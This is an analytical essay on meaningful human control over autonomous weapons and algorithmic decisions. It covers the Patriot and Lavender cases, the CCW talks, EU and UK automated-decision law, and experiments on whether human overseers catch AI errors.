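A small British campaign group, Article 36, tried to supply the missing standard. Its name comes from a treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The British government had told Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 paper, the Ministry of Defence wrote that it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought the second kind of drone would be legal if it applied the laws of war properly.

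Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that somebody will always set some parameters for a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. The group asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting the target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) added that control has to mean more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

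The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Article 36 (2016) says that it coined the phrase and that others have since used it in different ways. The phrase was a major theme when 87 countries met at the UN in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*. But people often left off the last part, "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that the shorter phrase could mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. A ship's captain who decides when to switch on an automatic anti-missile gun controls the weapon but not each attack.

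### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined meaningful human control philosophically in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going outside to help an injured stranger recognises a good reason but can't act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its crew and their procedures as one process through which people act, and they adapt both conditions to it.

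The first condition is tracking. The system must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the human and the effect. Part of this is getting the facts right. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target. The system tracks P if

- it would register children if P were true, and
- it would not register children if P were false.

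Both have to hold across a range of possible situations, not only the one that occurred. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The system must also act on the facts, so a weapon that registers children and fires anyway fails if its users would have wanted it to stop. The system doesn't have to be infallible, and how reliable it must be depends on what it is for.

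The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for what it does. The responsibility can come from an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who could not control the car when it crashed but had chosen to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody to have both the knowledge and the motive to prevent the harm, not just to be there to blame afterwards.

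Appointing a responsible person is not enough for meaningful human control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) uses the Tempe crash as an example. Uber could not have satisfied the tracing condition just by designating the safety driver as responsible, because the driver also needed suitable training and a system that made it feasible to step in.

### One strike, step by step

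Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher in a farmyard and sends a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. Its software recognises launchers by their shape and heat. Nobody approves the final dive, but an operator can call it off by radio.

A test of tracking starts by changing the facts of the case. The commander would not attack if children were in the yard, and some come out to play while the drone is circling. If the software detects people and breaks off, or the operator sees them in time to call off the attack, the arrangement responds to the commander's reason. If the software recognises only launchers and the operator cannot see the yard, the drone attacks anyway. This second arrangement fails the tracking condition even when the yard is empty and the strike goes as planned, because the drone would still have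 attacked if children had been there.

In the next case, the yard stays the same but the reasons change, because a ceasefire begins or the commander learns that the launcher's crew wants to surrender. The drone's camera can't detect either, so tracking the reasons now depends on the radio link, which jamming would break.

Nobody here satisfies both parts of the tracing condition, which are knowing the drone's limits and accepting responsibility for the strike. The developer knows that the camera can't see anyone under a tin roof but assumes that the army will allow for this. The commander expects to answer for the strike but believes that the drone can detect people anywhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between programmers and commanders, in which nobody intends to misuse the weapon.

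| Variation | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Software can't detect people, and the commander thinks it can | Fails | Fails |
| Software can't detect people, so the commander uses it only over empty desert for ten minutes | Met, thanks to the choice of place and time | Met |
| Software detects people, but everyone involved regards the result as the machine's doing | Met | Fails |
| Software can't detect people, and the commander knows this but attacks the farm anyway | Met, on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account | Met |

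In the last row, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that such a commander is in control of the weapon because it responds to the commander's reasons, even bad ones. The attack is a deliberate crime, and the commander is clearly responsible. Meaningful human control therefore does not guarantee that a strike is lawful or humane. The result also depends on whose reasons count as relevant, and if the laws of war decide that, the attack fails the tracking condition.

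Kozlovski adds that the reasons may not settle what to do. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but as Article 36 notes, nobody can say exactly when harm becomes excessive. If an elderly farmer is asleep in the house, one careful commander might attack and another might wait. Software can't track the right answer if there isn't one. Somebody has to choose, perhaps by typing a number into a settings file months before the strike, and that choice needs a sign-off as much as the strike does.

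### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed the three men on board.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no answer, probably because the aircraft's transponder had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

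The British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could match them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

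This crew was in the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition, because they decided to fire. But they had no information of their own that gave them reason to doubt the system's classification. Their one independent check, the transponder, failed, and its silence seemed to confirm the classification. A veto is of little use to a person who has only the system's output to judge by.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on April 2 after the software misidentified it as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who earlier worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The software was set to fire automatically, but it could not do so while the crew kept the launchers on standby. When what looked like a missile appeared, headquarters told the crew to bring the launchers to "ready". They did so without fully realising that the standby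 setting was what prevented automatic fire. The change seemed to be a preparatory step, but the system fired without a further command.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report and found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would be friendly aircraft. The true share would depend on how many sorties came within range of a battery, but crews clearly had more reason for doubt than their training suggested. The board recommended giving operators more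 involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

Patriot crews have little time to decide because missiles are fast. An army choosing people to bomb can often take longer, but the Israeli army reportedly chose not to in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army was using a system called Lavender to identify people to kill. Lavender doesn't fire anything, and Stop Killer Robots accepts in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* that it is not an autonomous weapon, but the campaign is concerned about automation bias and the loss of human control.

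In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, reporter Yuval Abraham explains the system the Israeli army used to identify targets in Gaza. According to the investigation's sources, machine-learning software scanned Gaza's population of more than two million and rated how likely each person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army then picked a threshold and treated everyone above it as a member. A source told the Guardian that the system produced 37,000 potential human targets at its peak, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

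Human review of targets reportedly became much weaker early in the war in Gaza. Fortune (2024) reports that the Israeli army had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment showed that the target was a senior Hamas operative. Several people would discuss each target, and a legal adviser signed off. After the change, officers reportedly had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence. Longreads' *Lavender, the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes a passage saying that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One source told the Guardian that they had "zero added-value as a human". Abraham also reports that the army permitted up to 20 civilian deaths for each suspected junior militant.

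The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. The IDF told the Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Commanders must also weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike.

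Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the two accounts overlap more than they seem to. The army describes what its directives require and the sources describe what officers did, so both could be right about the checks if officers had permission to skip them or ignored the rules. They do contradict each other on whether software rated people as likely militants. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the army's systems. But several insiders described the same quick approvals, and the army didn't say in its reply how long its analysts' examinations took.

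Sources cited by Ynetnews said the intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that Lavender was 90% accurate, and that the army approved its extensive use. If that rate held for the entire list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The rate may not have held, because lowering the threshold adds people whose identification is less certain, and a sample taken at the old threshold doesn't measure the error rate among them.

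The reported check could correct very little of this. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Confirming that the target is a man catches only the mistakes that involve women. If women made up 5% of those wrongly marked, the check would remove 185 errors and leave 3,515. It would rarely remove anyone who belonged on the list, so it passes the earlier test of whether review removes more errors than it adds. But when the decision is whether to kill someone, an organisation also has to consider how many errors remain.

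Automation bias may have played a part, but the sources mostly describe orders and pressure. One said superiors shouted at them to produce more targets. *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* (Kozlovski, 2024) reports that a related system, the Gospel, allowed the army to produce 100 new bombing targets a day. Officers under that pressure are in much the same position as the staff who sent out Robodebt notices without proper review, but the consequences for the people on the list are far worse.

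If the reporting is accurate, Lavender satisfies Article 36's requirement for a positive human action but not its requirement for information, since officers did not know why the software had suggested a given person. It also fails the tracking condition. If the software gave a high rating to a nurse because he had a militant's old phone, an officer who checked only the nurse's sex would approve the strike just as they would for a fighter.

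Tracing is less clear-cut. The officers who approved targets did not understand the system, but whoever authorised its use after seeing the 90% figure knew its most important limitation and may well have understood that they would have to answer for it. Focusing only on the approving officer would risk creating another moral crumple zone. A 2024 Verfassungsblog article denies that systems like Lavender create a "responsibility gap" and argues that the law can still assign responsibility for their recommendations.

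Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take precautions to verify that a target is military. According to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, debate about this duty has concentrated on operators, including their biases and how long they have to decide. But a junior officer doesn't usually decide that 20 seconds is enough, and the people who set the pace and the threshold have more power over how many mistakes get through.

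### Control or judgment

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the word "control" or require a human to approve each attack. The revised directive requires realistic testing, and a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the directive exempts some supervised defences against incoming missiles. DiNapoli writes in 2026 that the United States has still not expressly adopted a universal standard for AI in targeting.

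In a submission quoted by Masoud Zamani in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the United States argues that focusing on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", that no single level of human judgment suits every context, and that computers may perform some functions better than people. For example, a pilot cannot influence an unguided bomb after releasing it. A guided bomb also falls without the pilot's input, but it corrects its own course and is more likely to hit the target the pilot chose. Requiring hands-on control might therefore lead to more civilian deaths.

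Zamani is sympathetic to parts of this criticism. In a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General, states listed what humans should keep:

- sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings
- the ability to exercise the judgment that the law requires
- the power to limit the weapon's tasks and targets
- the power to restrict how long, where and on what scale it operates
- the power to change its mission
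- the power to interrupt or deactivate it

A munition that can't be recalled fails the last of these, though it may be easy to establish who launched it. Remote control can also fail, as it often did with Russia's Uran-9 combat robot in Syria. Zamani thinks meaningful human control works better as a guide for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test to apply in battle.

The guided bomb is a weak objection to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, because they don't equate control with steering. By their definition, the pilot has more control over the guided bomb, since it responds better to the pilot's reasons for choosing that target. The American wording is weak in a different way, because "appropriate" sets no minimum and the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies a standard of meaningful human control,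 in a disjointed form, and should adopt it openly for targeting. If so, accepting the phrase might require fewer changes to American weapons than the diplomatic dispute suggests, though it would give other countries a standard to hold the United States to.

### Can limits replace live supervision?

Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about whether somebody has to be present at the time of the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast Peter Asaro and others, who hold that a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens, with Mark Roorda, who argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures can be enough. A commander who follows those procedures will use the weapon only where it can be expected to behave as intended. If the commander uses it anywhere else, responsibility for the result traces back to that decision.

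Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that current procedures ensure it. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law where it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off immediately. A rule that makes the general responsible doesn't give the general this knowledge. People who rely heavily on computers may also feel less responsible for the results, which would undermine the other half of the tracing condition.

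The Tornado shootdown supports their doubts. The Patriot's classification criteria were limits people had set beforehand, and nobody had adapted them to the war the crew was fighting.

Advance limits also become less reliable with time. Suppose a commander has checked that the farmyard is empty, and civilians wander in at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that nobody has entered after *t* hours is

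e^(−t/2).

It is 92% after ten minutes but 5% after six hours. A ten-minute limit can therefore provide much of the protection that a live supervisor would, while a drone that circles all afternoon needs someone watching or software that reliably detects people. At sea, where civilians seldom appear unexpectedly, a longer limit may be safe. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several target objects, but says that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target, context and effects.

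### Where the rules stand

No treaty specifically requires meaningful human control over weapons. The main forum for negotiating one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. JURIST reports that they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty at a conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

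The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down. Both the praise and the regret are reasonable. The experts now have the job of drafting a text, but under the consensus rule any of the states that blocked a treaty mandate can block a binding result.

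Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account did say the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

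The Chinese wording is in writing but covers AI in general, so it leaves open who must approve a strike and what they must know. Bessent's version covers military decisions, but neither government has published it as a commitment. His version is also easy to satisfy, because an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man counts as involved in the decision.

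## European law on automated decisions and human oversight

EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. If a bank clerk refuses a loan because the customer's credit score is too low, the customer's rights can therefore depend on whether the clerk's part in the decision counts as human participation. The clerk's involvement is slight, much like that of the officer with 20 seconds per target. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) protected a customer in this position without deciding what the clerk had contributed.

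### Who refused the loan?

A lender had refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after the German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the law.

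Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

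In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU treated this right as a prohibition that binds organisations even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. Nobody disputed that software produced the credit score, and the court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. On the effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the credit bureau's calculation of that score is itself an automated decision.

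The judges' practical argument is more persuasive than their reading of the word "decision". If the bank alone had made the decision, OQ could have asked the bank how the score worked, but banks generally don't know. SCHUFA knows, but it would have owed her no explanation because it had decided nothing. The court therefore put legal duties on the company that supplies the baseline recommendation, even though a different company signs off.

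Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends heavily on how lenders behave, because the score counted as a decision on the basis of a factual finding. Suppose two banks each receive 200 applications with scores below the usual cut-off. The first refuses 196 of them, while the second reads the applicants' payslips and lends to 60. The bureau calculates the scores the same way for both banks and might not know how each bank uses them, yet its score is probably a decision for the first bank's applicants and may not be one for the second's.

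A high rate of agreement with the score can't show whether a clerk reviewed applications carefully. The CJEU didn't need to decide whether clerks were careful, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that the score normally determined the outcome. But a bank that wanted to escape the ruling could approve a few applicants with low scores just to change its statistics, without reviewing any application more carefully.

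The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. That court had serious doubts because the German statute regulates the use of scores, not their creation.

The same problem arises outside lending. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The EDPS says officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement. It advises presuming that a system is making the decisions wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and setting up oversight accordingly. This is guidance on good practice rather than an interpretation of Article 22, but it reaches much the same conclusion as the SCHUFA ruling.

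### What the applicant can find out

An Austrian case shows what a person gains once a score counts as a decision. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. The Viennese court that heard her case said this explanation even suggested that her credit was good.

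That court appointed an expert, who thought the woman should get the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different people get the same value. The expert also thought the woman should see a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that a person whose credit is assessed automatically has a genuine right to an explanation, which neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would provide. The credit agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. One acceptable way is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, a point also made in the court's press release,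 the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

For example, an agency might write that an applicant scored 560 against a cut-off of 600, and would have scored 615 if its records had shown two years at her present address instead of six months. If she has lived there for nine years, she now knows which record to dispute. The explanation lets her raise a deviation flag herself, and she often has the best private information about her own case. Without the explanation, she would have to guess what to contest, so her right to contest the decision would be of little use.

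But the expert was right that a simple explanation can be false, and CK could not have discovered this from the explanation alone. The court therefore requires the agency to explain any difference between the assessment it described to her and the one that led to the refusal. If the agency thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The CJEU also held that EU law doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

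### Article 14, clause by clause

The GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, while the EU's AI Act regulates the people who build and use the system. The Act's human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess whether consumers are creditworthy. A provider develops the system and a deployer uses it. In the loan example at the start, the company that sold the scoring model would be the provider and the bank would be the deployer.

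The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The clause covers understanding the system's capacities and limits, and monitoring it. A branch manager should know, for instance, that the model was trained on salaried employees and does worse with the self-employed. Monitoring includes spotting anomalies and unexpected performance, which is hard to do one file at a time. A chart would show, for example, that approvals for the self-employed had fallen by half in a month.

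The Act names automation bias but requires only awareness of it. No one has to show that awareness reduces the bias, and the evidence gives little reason to assume that it does. Few physicians in the heart-sound experiment noticed the AI getting worse. The duty falls on the provider, who can write a warning in the manual but has no influence over the manager's workload or bonus.

Managers need to interpret the model's output correctly. A manager who reads a 4% chance of default as a score out of 100, or as the chance that the model is wrong, will make mistakes even without disagreeing with the model.

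**Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** This clause is the closest to the everyday idea of an override. It lets a person disregard a recommendation before it takes effect or reverse a decision afterwards. However, being able to override a system doesn't help a manager whose boss discourages it, as happened in the Polish job centres.

Article 14 calls for people to be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is easy for a lender, since loan applications can wait in a queue. It is harder for software that helps to run a gas network, because a sudden halt could be the most dangerous thing the software does. The provider has to work out beforehand what a safe stop would be.

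A further paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1%, so 10 false matches in 1,000 will get through instead of 100. If the mistakes all come from near-doubles who would fool anyone, the second checker will catch none of them and all 100 will get through. Working separately stops one checker from copying the other, but the same blurred photograph can still mislead both.

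The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for policing, migration, border control or asylum if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are probably the settings where a false match can do a person the most harm.

### The deployer's duties, and when they start

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the organisation using the system. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. When it uses a high-risk system of the kinds listed in the Act's Annex III to make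 or help make decisions about people, it must tell them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules, which include rules on recording overrides of internal credit ratings.

"Authority" and "support" are the most useful words in that list because they address why people in earlier cases went along with a system they doubted. The EDPS gives another example, from 2020, when England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades and about 40% of students got lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group that had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Members of such a group could not serve as overseers under Article 26.

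The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but shortly before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit, hiring and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, under Annex I.

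The transitional rules may matter more than the delay. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are further units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. A lender that buys a scoring system in November 2027 and does not change its design could use it for years without Articles 14 and 26 applying. Article 22 of the GDPR would still protect loan applicants.

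### Britain asks about meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The matching rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), require anyone judging how meaningful the involvement was to consider how far profiling produced the decision. They also let a minister declare by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

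This test depends on the clerk's contribution, which the CJEU did not have to assess. A clerk who can only pass on a refusal is not meaningfully involved, even if the refusal carries the clerk's name. It is less clear whether the British wording would cover a credit bureau, as the SCHUFA ruling does. The wording concerns involvement in taking "the decision", and a British court might find that only the lender takes one.

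Britain's rules on automated decisions changed on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | A high-risk use or product | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
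| What follows | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Provider and deployer must make oversight possible | Mostly allowed, with safeguards |
| Applies | Since 2018 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since February 2026 |

A ban on automated decisions gives an organisation a strong reason to add a person to the process and call the decision human. The British rules weaken that motive by letting a company admit that its software decides, provided it gives people information about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An applicant may be better off with an openly automated decision and a real appeal than with a clerk who approves whatever the software recommends. But the applicant loses the general protection against being judged by software, and an appeal only helps people who make one.

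The details depend on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, which updated its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on March 31. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, a reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, because it happens before there is an actual decision to influence. So a credit committee that caps automatic loans at €2,000 exercises what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control, but the cap alone wouldn't make each loan a human decision.

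The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Final guidance was due later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice, according to the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*.

### Do overseers catch the errors?

All these rules assume that a trained person with the power to intervene will improve the decisions. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Participants made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated and others with recommendations from an AI designed to be fair.

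The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, though the professionals' own biases still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that professionals need guidance on when to override the AI.

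Equal rates of agreement don't quite prove that the overseers missed the bias, since a biased system also makes many reasonable recommendations, but the outcomes also suggest that they missed it. Noticing it may have been nearly impossible. If a system marks every woman down by a few points, each rejection looks like an ordinary close call, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of cases. An auditor with the records needs to look for that pattern, because even careful review of single files won't reveal it.

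*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied the effort of making a correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment, which had 2,784 participants. Online workers in the United States looked at tables from company reports and judged whether a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, presented as an AI's reading of the table, was right. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, and the others also had to type in the correct ones.

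People who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer answers. They let more errors through, but the extra effort also discouraged them from "correcting" figures that were already right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

Making overrides laborious does not necessarily harm quality, contrary to the usual lesson. Four of the seven scored answers were wrong, a far higher share than in most working systems. If a bank's model is wrong in only 5% of cases, a small fall in needless overrides could easily outweigh a larger fall in useful ones, so a little friction might improve accuracy. It would still harm applicants whose cases the model gets wrong and nobody corrects. A lender that cares more about them than about overall accuracy should make objecting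 as easy as agreeing.

For half the participants, the AI's first three answers were all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven, although three errors in a row are a much clearer warning than a paragraph in a manual. Participants caught 82% of misread digits but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. This difference supports Article 14's clause on understanding the system more than its clause on awareness. Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. A bonus of £0.75 for the top tenth of participants made no difference.

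*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's output. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations so that very different tasks could be compared.

| Comparison | Difference in performance |
|---|---|
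| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. These experiments are now mostly out of date as a measure of what AI can do. But if the pattern still holds, better models will have moved more tasks into the last row of the table. Human oversight would then tend to lower average accuracy in the cases where a company has the best reason to use the system. Average accuracy doesn't capture some of the purposes of oversight, such as preventing a rare disaster or hearing an applicant's objection, and few of these experiments tested those.

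### Does the overseer make a bad tool respectable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reached a harsher conclusion before most of this evidence appeared. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and correcting its errors. He argued that the policies also do harm, because an agency can point to the human overseer as the safeguard and adopt a faulty or controversial tool without anyone settling whether it should be used. If the tool later injures someone, the overseer can be blamed.

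Green proposes moving the burden from the overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. An agency that could not produce the evidence would have to drop the tool or find another safeguard.

Defenders of the European rules can partly answer this criticism. Article 14 aims human oversight especially at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. On paper, then, having a human overseer doesn't excuse a bad tool. The SCHUFA ruling also makes a nominal human reviewer less useful as legal protection. And some reviewers do contribute something, like the emergency doctors who treated patients with gut bleeding.

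Another argument for human oversight doesn't depend on accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit or a job may reasonably want a person to listen to them and answer for the result, even if that person changes few decisions. This is a good reason to give people a hearing, but a much weaker reason to have an official glance at every file beforehand, since the person affected never meets that official.

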